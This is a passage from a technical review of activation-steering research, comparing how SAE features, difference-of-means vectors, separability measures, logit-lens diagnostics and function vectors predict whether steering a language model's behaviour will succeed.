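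The edited images are better evidence than an ordinary feature label. In normal driving data, a feature could appear to detect stop signs because cars near stop signs are usually slow. The edits hold past motion fixed, which rules out that explanation. They show only what affects the feature, so the researchers had to steer it to learn its effect on the model. They steered each feature in the scenes where it was most active, and its effect might be different in other scenes.

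One likely reason for the agreement is that the features were close to the output. The final SAE is applied to the vector that the model turns into candidate paths without any further transformer layers. This fits Arad and colleagues' finding that features with high output scores are mostly in late layers. But closeness to the output isn't enough, because many late-layer features in Gemma still steered poorly.

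Results from ReFT-r1 suggest that control also depends on how a feature is trained. ReFT-r1 is trained both to detect a concept in labelled text and to steer the model towards it. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, its steering score was about twice that of the difference-of-means vector and more than three times that of the best-detecting SAE feature. One direction can evidently do both fairly well if it is trained to, whereas SAEs are usually trained only for accurate reconstruction with few active features.

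Success also meant different things in the two kinds of study. In the driving study, steering with a stop-sign feature would count as working if the car braked, since braking is the right response to a stop sign. In the language studies, researchers usually expected a feature that detects a word to make the model write that word. But when Arad and colleagues steered strongly with the "primary" feature, the model wrote "school", which readers often expect after "primary". By the standard of the driving study, this feature controlled the model predictably.

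If this is right, a detector's label may be more useful for predicting how the model will respond to the concept than whether the model will mention it. Other features that Arad and colleagues examined fit this idea. Steering with a feature for "contact" produced "lenses", and steering with one for "have" produced "been". Features with high input scores tended to make the model write words that often occur alongside their top token, regardless of their output scores, though that analysis covered only 100 to 200 word pairs per model. A more direct test would record what the model usually writes after a feature activates in ordinary text, then check whether steering with the feature makes the same words more likely.

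## Does clean separation in the training activations predict a steering vector's success?

A difference-of-means steering vector comes from labelled examples, so researchers can check those examples for signs that the vector will work. Interest in such checks grew out of disappointing results in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024), which tested these vectors on Llama 2-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat using multiple-choice questions about dozens of behaviours. By Braun's account, some behaviours responded strongly and others hardly at all, and on a significant share of questions steering had the opposite of the intended effect. Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other, which suggests that the difficulty depends more on the dataset than on the model.

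Tan and colleagues also devised the steerability slope that Bhattarai and Alhanai use. It is the rate at which the average of m rises with the coefficient, where

m = logit(answer that shows the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

If m averages −1, 0.5 and 2 at α = −1, 0 and 1, the slope is 1.5. The slope would also be 1.5 if m rose by 4 per unit of α on half the questions and fell by 1 on the rest, so Braun also measures the share of questions on which steering lowers m.

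### Three measures of separation

For each training question, let Δ be the activation after the answer that shows the behaviour minus the activation after the other answer. The steering vector s is the average of these differences. The first measure is how closely they agree with it:

directional agreement = average of cos(Δ, s)

The second is the discriminability index, d′. It projects each activation onto s, which gives one set of numbers p⁺ for the behaviour and another set p⁻ for its opposite:

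d′ = |mean(p⁺) − mean(p⁻)| / √(½ (var(p⁺) + var(p⁻)))

The third is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which counts the spread in every direction:

SNR = ‖s‖² / (total variance of h⁺ + total variance of h⁻)

Here the total variance is the sum of the variances of all the entries in the activation.

Suppose a dataset, invented for illustration, has two questions, and each activation has two entries. The first entry mostly reflects the behaviour. The second is 2 when the answer is the letter A and −2 when it is B.

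| | Shows the behaviour | Doesn't show it |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | (5, 2) | (1, −2) |
| Question 2 | (3, −2) | (−1, 2) |

The averages are (4, 0) and (0, 0), so s = (4, 0). The projections onto s are 5 and 3 for the behaviour and 1 and −1 for its opposite. They have a variance of 1 in each group, so d′ = 4 / 1 = 4. The total variance is 1 + 4 = 5 in each group, so the SNR is 16 / 10 = 1.6. The differences are (4, 4) and (4, −4), both at 45 degrees to s, so the directional agreement is 0.71.

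Now suppose the letter had twice the effect, so that the second entry was 4 or −4. The SNR would fall to 16 / 34 ≈ 0.47 and the directional agreement to 0.45, but s would still be (4, 0) and d′ would still be 4. The format of the questions can therefore lower the SNR and the directional agreement without harming the steering vector.

### Results on multiple-choice questions

Braun compared 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, including a preference for small immediate rewards and a willingness to manipulate people. Braun built each vector from layer 13 activations on 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. Behaviours with higher directional agreement had larger average effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired, as did behaviours with a higher d′. For the least steerable behaviours, many of the individual activation differences were nearly at right angles to the steering vector.

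Bhattarai and Alhanai extended the comparison to six models, every layer, and 38 datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety. They also tried two more elaborate measures, manifold capacity and intrinsic dimension. Manifold capacity is higher when the two groups stay separable in fewer random dimensions. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the differences Δ occupy. The table gives each measure's Pearson and Spearman correlations with steerability.

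| Model | SNR | Directional agreement | Manifold capacity | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.77 / 0.68 | 0.70 / 0.69 | 0.56 / 0.63 | 0.21 / −0.08 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.81 / 0.74 | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.62 / 0.66 | 0.34 / 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.82 / 0.65 | 0.81 / 0.66 | 0.76 / 0.54 | 0.30 / 0.12 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 / 0.79 | 0.82 / 0.81 | 0.71 / 0.66 | 0.39 / 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 / 0.62 | 0.63 / 0.64 | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.16 / 0.06 |
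| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.75 / 0.68 | 0.68 / 0.73 | 0.47 / 0.58 | 0.25 / 0.05 |

These correlations are much stronger than those for decoder crowding, although the two kinds of study measure steerability differently. Bhattarai and Alhanai call the SNR the best predictor, and it has the highest Pearson correlation on five of the six models. Directional agreement has a slightly higher rank correlation than the SNR on all six, so the two are about equally useful for ranking behaviours.

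Each observation is one dataset at one layer, so a correlation could arise just because some layers are better than others for both separation and steering. To control for this, the researchers subtracted each layer's average from both quantities and correlated what was left. Across all the models, the SNR's correlations were then 0.74 (Pearson) and 0.72 (Spearman). When they subtracted each dataset's average instead, the Pearson correlation was still 0.74, but the Spearman correlation was only 0.56. The SNR seems better at ranking behaviours at a given layer than at ranking layers for a given behaviour. The reported confidence intervals are narrow, but neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the observations provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones would.

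Part of the correlation may also come from how the slope and SNR are measured. The researchers add α times s without scaling s to a fixed length, so a longer vector has a larger effect at the same α. Suppose two behaviours have steering vectors with the same effect per unit of length and activations with the same spread, but one vector is twice as long. Its slope will be twice as large and its SNR four times as large. The SNR would then predict the slope even though neither direction was more effective per unit of length.

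Some evidence supports this explanation. On the personality datasets, the squared length of s alone had a Pearson correlation of 0.60 to 0.72 with steerability on the Qwen and Gemma models, compared with 0.58 to 0.81 for the SNR. On the two Llama models, the Pearson correlation for length was close to zero, but the rank correlations were 0.44 and 0.49. Braun also found that the more steerable behaviours had longer differences Δ. Repeating the experiments with all the vectors scaled to the same length would show how much of the correlation remains.

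### Does separation show that the vector points the right way?

Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that separation predicts steering because it indicates how close s is to the true direction of the behaviour. Nobody knows the true direction in a real model, so they generated artificial activations:

x = a·v₀ + Σ bᵢvᵢ

Here v₀ is the true direction, and the other vectors are background features, 20 to 120 of which are active at a time. The coefficient a is higher on average in the positive examples, while the background features behave the same way in both groups. The researchers computed s from 400 pairs and measured its cosine similarity to v₀. Over 6,000 runs, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the SNR. The SNR was only weakly related to the number of active background features (−0.33) and unrelated to the maximum overlap between features (−0.01).

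However, a correlation this high follows almost directly from the way they generated the data. Let g be the average gap in a between the two groups, and let N be the denominator of the SNR. Averaging over n pairs leaves random noise in s with a squared length of about N/n, so ‖s‖² ≈ g² + N/n. Then

cos²(s, v₀) ≈ g² / (g² + N/n) ≈ 1 − 1 / (n × SNR)

With 400 pairs, an SNR of 0.005 implies a cosine similarity of about 0.71, and an SNR of 0.02 implies about 0.94. In this setting, the SNR predicts recovery because it shows how much random noise is left after averaging.

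A real steering vector can also have errors that averaging doesn't fix. If the answers that show a behaviour are also consistently more polite, s will point partly towards politeness. This would increase the SNR while pulling s away from the true direction. The problem couldn't arise in the artificial data, because no background feature differed systematically between the groups.

Random noise also seems too small to explain most failures in real models. Braun found that for most of the 36 behaviours, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the vector from 500 pairs. This figure is somewhat inflated because the 150 pairs were drawn from the 500. Vectors for less steerable behaviours needed more examples to stabilise, but a stable vector can still steer poorly. Braun attributes this to some behaviours being too complicated for a single direction to capture.

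It's also unclear whether there is one true direction. Braun built vectors from seven prompt formats, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples or a filled-in answer. For the same behaviour, the formats gave noticeably different directions that worked about equally well. This doesn't rule out a single true direction, because two vectors can be equally close to it without being close to each other. For example, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) both have a cosine similarity of 0.71 to (1, 0, 0), but only 0.5 to each other.

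Both studies report only correlations, so some other property of a behaviour might make it both well separated and easy to steer. They also test only difference-of-means vectors and measure success by the logits of multiple-choice answers.

### Choosing a layer

Braun steered at a single layer, so some behaviours that seemed hard to steer may just have needed a different one. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that behaviours are commonly mistaken for hard to steer in this way. They studied rank-1 steering, which means steering along a single direction, and argue that a good vector often exists but the right layer and coefficient are difficult to find. They tested 20 concepts, from sycophancy to an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge, on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The models wrote free-form answers, which avoids the limits of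 multiple-choice logits. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 100 for the concept and for coherence, and the score for a setting was the average of the two grades.

To predict which layers would work for steering, they used five pairs of prompts, each with 100 questions. One prompt in each pair encouraged the concept and the other discouraged it. For each pair and question, they took the difference between the two activations at the last token of the prompt, which gave 500 differences per layer. A layer's alignment is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of these differences. They built the steering vector from activations averaged over the model's answers instead, because vectors built that way steered better.

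An optimiser then searched for the best layer and coefficient, using 50 trials of 100 answers each. When Robertson and colleagues restricted it to the 15 layers with the highest alignment, the average number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score fell from 13.7 to 8.2, a reduction of about 40%, or roughly 550 answers per concept. The best score changed by only 0.16 points on average. However, nobody knows the best score during a search, and the restriction saves trials only for someone who stops before completing all 50.

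A more serious problem is that the comparison was with a search of every layer, when an experienced researcher might search only the middle of the network. On Gemma 3 27B, the best setting for 19 of the 20 concepts was between layers 28 and 42. Across the three models, the best band of 15 consecutive layers for each model contains the best layer in 53 of 60 cases, or 88%, compared with 75% for the 15 layers with the highest alignment. Picking the bands with hindsight makes them look better than they would in practice, but the result raises doubts about whether alignment beats this simple rule. Billa's rival predictor, based on the logit lens, needs the same comparison.

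Restricting the search noticeably lowered the best score in 8 of the 60 cases. For the Golden Gate concept on Gemma 2 2B, the best layers were 24 and 25, but alignment was higher in earlier layers, and the score fell by about 9 points. Robertson and colleagues found that such failures are more likely when the layers with high alignment at the end of the prompt differ from those with high alignment during the answer. When the layers differed, they searched the top layers from both lists, which reduced the failures from eight to four. They don't report testing this rule on new concepts.

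They also tried to predict how well a concept could be steered at all, using what they call granularity:

granularity = (average cosine between differences from the same question) / (average cosine between all differences)

If the averages were 0.6 and 0.5, the granularity would be 1.2. A high value means that the prompts for each question give similar directions but the direction changes between questions, so a single vector has to be a compromise. Concepts with higher granularity had lower best scores (ρ = −0.46) and took more trials to steer well (ρ = 0.37). The correlation with best score also holds within each model, at −0.38 to −0.51 in the published scores, so differences between models don't fully explain it. It is still too weak to justify giving up on a concept without trying to steer it.

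### Steering tool use despite irregular geometry

Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, describe a case in which steering worked although the activations looked disorderly. The five models they studied had 7 to 70 billion parameters and could run code, search the web or ask the user a question. Each step had to begin with a heading naming the action. The steering vector was the average activation at the marker that opens a reasoning heading, minus the average at the marker that opens a tool heading. Adding this vector whenever a model began a heading should discourage tool use.

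On maths problems, this reduced Llama 3.1 8B's tool calls from 1.93 to 0.35 per problem, while accuracy fell from 51.0% to 48.3%. The effect was weaker when the models needed current information from the web, and one model, Mistral-Nemo, did not search any less.

If a single linear direction represented tool use, activations at tool headings should point consistently away from the steering vector. But Chen and colleagues found that the cosine similarities were widely spread with two peaks, and were close to zero on the 70-billion-parameter model. They suggest that the geometry is irregular because the model's information about its tools comes from the prompt, not from training. They conclude that a vector can control behaviour without a clean linear structure.

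But the cosine similarity between an activation and a steering vector doesn't measure separation. The activations (100, 1) and (100, −1) have similarities of about 0.01 and −0.01 to the direction (0, 1), yet that direction separates them perfectly. On the largest model, the steering vector separated the two kinds of heading well, with an AUROC of 0.945. If both groups were bell-shaped with equal spread, d′ would be about 2.3. So tool use isn't clearly an exception to the pattern Braun found.

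The same experiment does show that the direction with the best separation isn't always the best one for steering. Chen and colleagues compared five directions on 200 maths problems, after scaling them all to the same length:

| Direction | AUROC for separating headings | Tool calls per problem when steered |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.945 | 0.235 |
| Difference of means, adjusted for the variance of each entry | 0.961 | 0.405 |
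| Linear probe | 1.000 | 1.235 |
| Random | 0.614 | 1.680 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 0.631 | 1.755 |

The two meaningless directions separated the headings poorly and steered worst. But among the other three, better separation went with weaker steering, probably in part because a probe gives heavy weight to reliable differences, even small ones. Suppose the groups' means differ by 4 in one entry, with a standard deviation of 2, and by 0.2 in another, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The second entry separates the groups better (d′ is about 6.7, against 2), so the probe gives it much more weight. Steering with the probe then mostly changes an entry that barely differs between reasoning and tool use. Separation may therefore help in comparing behaviours that each have their own difference-of-means vector, but it is a poor way to choose between methods of building a vector for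 one behaviour.

Chen and colleagues suggest that steering worked because the headings concentrate the decision to use a tool into a single token. Steering at that token might be enough even if the model has no consistent direction for tool use. This is plausible because the model is choosing from a short list of headings there, as in a multiple-choice question. They also ruled out the simplest alternative, that the vector only suppresses the word "Code". On Llama 3.1 8B, the vector still removed 64% of tool calls when the model had to write its actions in JSON, which lacks those headings. A vector built from JSON answers removed only 15.5% of calls when the model used headings, so the effect does depend on the format.

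Neither result tests whether the single token explains the vector's success. Researchers could test this by adding the same vector at earlier tokens, or by steering a model that doesn't have to announce each action in a heading. If the vector worked just as well in those tests, the headings wouldn't explain its success.

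## Can reading intermediate layers through the output matrix show where steering works?

Clean separation between two kinds of example shows that a model distinguishes them, but not that the distinction affects what it writes. Billa's check with the logit lens instead assumes that an answer should be easier to change when it is in the form the output matrix uses. Billa takes three measurements at each layer and calls them the Linear Accessibility Profile.

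The main one is the accuracy of the logit lens:

A_lin(ℓ) = share of prompts for which the logit lens ranks the correct next token first at layer ℓ

If the lens ranks the right country first at layer 20 for 30 of 100 prompts like "Paris is the capital of", A_lin is 0.3 at that layer.

The second measurement looks for answers that the model holds in some other form. Billa trains a small nonlinear network to correct each activation before it goes through the output matrix. If A_mlp is the accuracy with this correction, the probe gap is

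Δ(ℓ) = A_mlp(ℓ) − A_lin(ℓ)

The third is the sensitivity to small random nudges, mentioned earlier:

λ(ℓ) = average of ‖f(h_ℓ + sε) − f(h_ℓ)‖ / s

Here f is the rest of the model up to the logits, ε is a random vector of length 1, and s is the size of the nudge. If a nudge of length 2 changes the logits by a vector of length 1,000, λ is 500. Billa expects steering to have unpredictable effects where λ is high.

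The first two measurements define three regimes. When A_mlp is low, Billa concludes that the model doesn't yet represent the answer and no steering method can work. When A_mlp is high but A_lin is low, the answer is present and amplifying an SAE feature might work, but difference-of-means steering should fail. When A_lin is high, difference-of-means steering should work. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers numbered from 0, A_lin was zero up to layer 15 for all five original prompt families and rose steeply between layers 18 and 24. Yet at layer 5, the nonlinear network could already continue sequences such as the days of the week with 91% accuracy.

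To explain why A_lin should predict steering, let C stand for the final normalisation followed by the output matrix. Billa argues that

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

so steering along d works if C(d) gives the target token a high score. This keeps only the direct term u·d from the earlier formula for the slope, so it is most plausible near the end of the network.

The explanation also doesn't account for why A_lin predicts the effect of steering better than C(d) does. On three models, the effect had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.90 with A_lin and 0.73 to 0.84 with the target's score in C(d). If C(d) determines the effect, it should be the better predictor, because A_lin is a property of the activations h and not of the steering vector d. Billa suggests that A_lin captures how the concept is organised in the output space as a whole. It might also capture something simpler, such as how well the model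 does the task.

### Which concepts can be steered?

For the main test, Billa wrote 25 families of prompts with two possible answers each, such as "Europe" and "Asia". Each answer was a single token and had about 22 items in four templates. Billa added the difference-of-means vector for the target answer to prompts with the other answer and recorded the largest increase in the target's probability at any layer. The table gives the rank correlation between this increase and the highest A_lin at any layer, with the number of families in brackets.

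| Model | All controlled families | Families with A_lin above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.86 (23) | 0.50 (9) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 (24) | 0.52 (12) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.86 (23) | 0.93 (10) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 (23) | 0.86 (13) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 (23) | 0.84 (14) |

Concepts near zero on both measures contribute a lot to the correlations in the first column. On Gemma, eight of the 24 families had a peak A_lin below 0.05, and steering raised the target's probability by at most 0.008 in those families. A researcher could reasonably use this cutoff to decide which concepts not to try steering. Among families with a peak A_lin above 0.1, the correlations on Gemma and Pythia are weak enough to be chance with so few families. Billa says the relationship is stronger on larger models, but Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest of the five, has the highest correlation among families above 0.1.

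The correlation was only 0.18 (p = 0.54) across the original, uncontrolled families, which included arithmetic, geography, sequences, analogies and word changes such as plurals. It's unclear which observations this figure covers. It can't be a rank correlation over five untied values, because that would be a multiple of 0.1, and the p-value would fit about 14 observations. The published values for Gemma alone give a correlation of 0.7, though five points are too few to show much. Billa attributes the weak correlation to differences between the families in the number of possible answers, the number of target prompts and the format. Two of the steering vectors also came from only three or four target prompts.

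This explanation is reasonable, but it limits the diagnostic's usefulness. Someone choosing between steering arithmetic and steering geography faces the same differences, and the controlled result doesn't show that A_lin can rank such dissimilar concepts.

The unmodified model's accuracy might predict where steering works as well as A_lin does, and measuring it requires no intermediate layers. Across the five original families, A_lin ranged from 0.47 to 0.95 on prompts that Gemma answered correctly, but only from 0 to 0.17 on prompts it got wrong. Much of the correlation might therefore arise because steering can't easily promote an answer that the model rarely gives anyway. Comparing the two predictors would test this, but Billa doesn't do so.

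A_lin measured on Gemma-2-2B also predicted the effect of steering on Qwen2.5-7B (ρ = 0.85) and Llama-3.1-8B (ρ = 0.88) almost as well as those models' own A_lin did. A researcher could therefore screen concepts on a small model first. This result suggests that A_lin partly measures how suitable the prompts and answers are, not just how one model represents them, though the same concepts near zero may account for much of the correlation here too.

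### Parity, gender and the length of the vector

Billa names two concepts that barely responded to steering despite a moderate A_lin. One is parity, whose answers are "even" and "odd". Billa reports its A_lin as 0.02 in the introduction, as an example of a concept that the diagnostic correctly rules out, but as 0.27 in the discussion, as a failure of the diagnostic. The detailed results for Gemma give 0.265 and reproduce the correlation of 0.52 in the table above, so the table evidently uses that value. The 0.02 may come from a different model, since the introduction's figure for continents doesn't match Gemma either.

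The prediction clearly failed for parity, at 0.265. Steering raised the target's probability by only 0.006, and C(d) ranked the word "odd" below more than 13,000 other tokens. So the logit lens could often read the answer from the activations even though the difference between the average activations didn't point towards it.

For gender ("he" or "she"), the increase is 0.012 in the discussion, with the explanation that the target already had a probability of about 0.4. But the increase is 0.151 in the detailed results, the third-largest of all 24 families, so by that figure gender isn't an exception.

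Parity also had an unusually short steering vector, with a length of 13.9 compared with 112.5 for continents. Like Bhattarai and Alhanai, Billa doesn't scale the vectors to a common length, so the diagnostic may partly predict which concepts have longer vectors. Across the ten families whose vector lengths the paper gives, the steering effect has a rank correlation of 0.69 with length and 0.55 with A_lin. Ten selected families aren't enough to establish which predictor is better, but length deserves a proper comparison with A_lin.

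Vector length also predicted the disturbance to unrelated prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Billa instead emphasises efficiency, the increase in the target's probability divided by that disturbance, and finds that it correlates with A_lin at 0.63 to 0.65. This correlation is partly due to how efficiency is defined, because A_lin already predicts the numerator. Efficiency can also make a useless intervention look good. Parity scored 3.4, slightly above the 3.3 for continents, because its vector had almost no effect on either the prompts it was meant to steer or the unrelated ones.

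### Which layer to use

Billa also compared ways of choosing a layer on Gemma-2-2B. The table shows the increase in the target's probability with each method.

| Family | Best of all 26 layers | Highest A_lin, excluding the last layer | Always the second-to-last layer | Layer where a linear probe is most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word changes | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | not tested |
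| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | not tested |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

Choosing the layer by A_lin gave the best layer or one almost as good in every case, but always using the second-to-last layer achieved 79% to 100% of the best effect. The success on geography also depends on excluding the last layer, because A_lin otherwise selects that layer, where steering achieved only 0.1% of the best effect.

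Always steering at the same layer is a strong baseline for behaviours as well as facts. Tan and colleagues found in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that the best layer was much the same across many of their datasets. Billa's demonstration uses a weaker baseline, the middle layer. Steering Gemma from "London" towards "Paris" at layer 22 made it place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France", while steering at layer 13, the middle layer, left its answer unchanged. However, any rule that favoured late layers would have done well on this task.

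The linear probe classified the activations with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering at early layers had no effect. Billa concludes that for steering to work, a concept must be aligned with the output matrix, not merely separable. The conclusion fits the earlier toy examples, but 93% is not a high accuracy if the probe was distinguishing the target answer from all others, as the explanation implies. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the target answer, so always guessing "other" would be right for 98% of them. The probe also didn't always choose a bad layer. On arithmetic, steering at the layer it chose gave 87% of the best effect.

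Across layers within one family, the correlation between A_lin and the effect was 0.72 to 0.87 on Gemma. This could arise just because both stay at zero for most of the network and then jump in the late layers. Billa controlled for a straight-line trend with depth, which reduced the pooled correlation to 0.51, but a straight line can't remove a shared jump. The sensitivity λ, which can be computed without knowing the answers, correlated more strongly with the effect than A_lin did for three of the five families, reaching −0.99 for arithmetic. Comparing only the late layers would show whether either measurement predicts the effect much better than depth alone.

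Decoding a model's activations more accurately doesn't necessarily help predict where steering will work. The tuned lens adds a learned correction at each layer and can often reveal an answer at an earlier layer than the logit lens. When Billa used it to choose where to steer, the chosen layer was the best one for geography, but steering at the chosen layers produced only 8% of the best effect for analogies and 47% for sequences.

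Refusal has no single correct token, so Billa replaced A_lin with a measure of separability. This measure correlated with steering success at 0.945 across eight layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The result is encouraging for separability as a predictor, but it doesn't test whether the logit lens can predict where steering works for behaviours such as refusal.

### Function vectors that the logit lens cannot read

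*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) found that steering often worked where the logit lens didn't, although Nadaf had expected the lens to explain why some steering vectors fail. The study used function vectors, which represent a task instead of an answer. For example, if a prompt lists "hot: cold" and "big: small" before "tall:", a model will usually give an antonym. A function vector is meant to capture this task so that the model gives antonyms without the examples.

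To make one, Nadaf took 15 inputs and recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, once with five worked examples in front and once without:

v = mean(h with examples) − mean(h without examples)

This vector is also a difference of means, but adding it should make the model say "short" after "tall" and "cold" after "hot", whereas each of Billa's vectors promotes one particular answer.

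The experiment covered 12 tasks, including antonyms, plurals, capitals and spelling words backwards, each with eight prompt templates. The six models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Nadaf steered at different layers with coefficients from 0.5 to 5 and counted an answer as correct if the right word appeared within the first few tokens, usually five. The logit lens succeeded on an unsteered prompt if the first token of the right answer was among its ten highest-scoring tokens. With a threshold of 10% accuracy for each, the 72 combinations of task and model divided as follows:

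| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens succeeds | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens fails | 10 | 1 |

The lens was nearly useless here for predicting whether steering would work. Steering succeeded in 95% of the combinations where the lens could decode the answer and in 91% of those where it couldn't.

Nadaf emphasises that steering without readability was much more common than the reverse, but this depends on how steering accuracy is summarised across templates, which the paper describes inconsistently. The stated rule averages accuracy over the eight templates, but the reported counts match accuracy with the best template. Applying the stated rule to the published averages gives 53, 8, 9 and 2, so the two kinds of mismatch (8 and 9 cases) are about equally common. Three of the eight cases in which only the lens succeeds are also doubtful, because they come from a sentiment-reversal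 task where the lens only had to tell positive from negative, and guessing would pass a 10% threshold.

The thresholds also favour steering, because Nadaf chose the best steering layer and coefficient on the same prompts used to report accuracy. For the logit lens, only the layer could be varied.

Before running any models, Nadaf registered a predicted range of steering accuracy for each task, based on the kind of computation the task seemed to need. All 12 averages were above their predicted ranges. Capitalising words, intended as a task on which steering would fail, averaged 47% instead of the predicted 0% to 5%, and giving a word's first letter averaged 63% instead of 5% to 20%. The type of task was therefore a poor guide to steering accuracy. Accuracy also varied between models. For naming the category a word belongs to, it was 8.5% on the base version of Llama and 90.2% on the base version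 of Gemma. *Steering off Course* (2025) also reports that the performance of function vectors varies widely between models.

The similarity between function vectors didn't help predict steering accuracy either. Nadaf used vectors made with one template to steer prompts in another. The cosine similarity between the two templates' vectors explained at most 1.1 percentage points of the variation in accuracy beyond what the task explained. A vector's accuracy on its own template correlated at 0.80 to 0.93 with its accuracy on others.

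### Does the logit lens still rank the tasks?

A yes-or-no table can hide a relationship between two continuous measures. With the sentiment task excluded, Nadaf's published figures give a rank correlation of about 0.62 to 0.84, depending on the model, between logit lens accuracy and average steering accuracy. Tasks that are easier to read with the logit lens tend to have higher accuracy after steering, which appears to support Billa.

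But Nadaf measures accuracy after steering, while Billa measures the change. A model that already gives most plurals correctly will score well after steering even if the vector adds little. Subtracting each model's unsteered accuracy leaves correlations of about −0.33 to 0.56. These somewhat understate how well the lens predicts improvement, because tasks that a model already does well leave less room to improve. Still, there is little sign that the lens predicts how much a function vector will help. Unsteered accuracy alone had a Pearson correlation of 0.73 to 0.87 with steered accuracy, so reading the intermediate layers may add nothing to testing the model without steering.

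### Are the answers really unreadable?

The most extreme example in Nadaf's study is the base version of Llama naming capitals. Steering at layer 4 gave 88% accuracy with the best template (the average was 66.5%), yet the capital was among the lens's top ten tokens for at most 5.6% of unsteered prompts. After steering, that share was still at most 7.8% at any later layer. Nadaf takes this as evidence that the vector works through a channel that the output matrix can't read.

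This interpretation has a problem, because the logit lens at the last layer is just the model's own output. If the steered model usually began its answer with the capital, the lens should have found it there. Perhaps the capital usually came a few tokens later, which would count as a success for steering but not for the lens. Or the lens may have been checking for the wrong token, since tokenizers often have separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it. Billa had to correct a similar error on Mistral, where the code was checking for a space marker instead of the digit after it. Comparing the lens at the last layer with the first token the model wrote would show which explanation is right.

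The same problem could affect the claim that model families work differently. On the object-colour task, steering the instruction-tuned Mistral raised the lens's accuracy from 1.2% to 91.8%. Accuracy hardly changed for Llama and Gemma on the tasks that the lens couldn't read. Nadaf suggests that function vectors write the answer into Mistral's activations but redirect the computation in the other two. Differences in tokenization or in where the answer begins might partly explain the contrast.

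Nadaf tried stronger ways of reading the activations. A simplified tuned lens, which could rescale and shift each entry but not mix entries, recovered one of 14 unreadable cases (the paper's main table lists 10). A nonlinear probe recovered five of the 10. To rule out memorisation, Nadaf required the probe to beat an identical one trained on shuffled answers.

The other five cases don't show that the answer was absent. Three concern object colours, for which there were only about eight possible answers. A probe can include all of them in its top ten without any information about the object, so both probes scored above 80%. The probe was weak on tasks where nearly every input has a different answer, because it had to produce words that weren't in its training data. On the base version of Gemma, it scored zero on plurals and past tenses, which the ordinary logit lens read with 80% and 67% accuracy.

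The vectors provide stronger evidence. Nadaf applied the output matrix to function vectors that steered with more than 90% accuracy and found mostly word fragments such as "deo" and "aber". On average, only 0.3% to 3.5% of the 50 highest-scoring tokens were a correct answer to any item in the task. Steering also worked best at early layers. For the capitals task, the best layer averaged 6.5 of 32 on the base version of Llama. Across all tasks and models where the lens eventually succeeded, it typically did so 12 layers after the best steering layer.

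### Do the two results conflict?

They do conflict if Billa's rules are meant to cover all difference-of-means vectors. Under those rules, such a vector should fail where A_lin is near zero and work best where A_lin is highest. But function vectors work at early layers where the lens can read almost nothing, so choosing the layer with the highest A_lin would send a researcher to the wrong part of the network. The conflict would remain even if the lens missed some answers in Nadaf's experiment, because Billa also found A_lin to be zero in early layers.

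The results are consistent if the diagnostic applies only to vectors that promote a particular answer. In the formula for the slope, u·d + (the contribution of later layers), a vector for the answer "Paris" can act mainly through the first term. This works best late in the network, after the model has computed an answer and before it outputs one. A vector for "name the capital" has to act through the second term, because the right token depends on the country and later layers must still look it up. Adding the vector near the end would leave too few layers to do this.

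This explanation is plausible but untested, because the studies also differ in their tasks, coefficients and measures of success. Nadaf tried coefficients up to 5, while Billa appears to have added each vector at its original length, so some of the early-layer failures might have occurred because the steering was too weak. To test the explanation directly, researchers could make both kinds of vector for the same task, steer the same prompts at every layer with the same range of coefficients, and record the change in the probability of the correct answer.

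A lens that included the later layers might work for both. The forum post *an exploration of the j lens* describes one such method, which measures how a small change at a given layer affects the output, averaged over many prompts. *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (Ayyub and Strand) uses a related calculation to find directions at one layer that have large effects at a later one, and needs only about 15 forward passes for each pair of layers. Averaging could still hide a function vector's effect, because the token the vector promotes changes with every prompt.

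## How much better is a forecast that uses a brief trial of the intervention?

Measurements on the unaltered model can show how later layers respond to a tiny change, but a useful intervention is usually much larger. Running the altered model for a few tokens shows how those layers respond to the actual steering vector, coefficient and prompt. But each combination of the three needs its own trial, whereas a static property such as decoder crowding gives one score per feature.

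To find out how much a short trial reveals, Fan and colleagues built ASTEER, a dataset of steered answers. They steered three small models (Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B) towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts, using difference-of-means vectors at 45 coefficients and probe vectors at 18. Running every combination produced about 1.4 million answers. A third of the concepts concern the surface of the text, such as emojis or exactly three bullet points. Another third concern its manner, such as sarcasm or an explicit warning. The rest concern personas, topics and overall form, such as answering as a lawyer or mentioning music.

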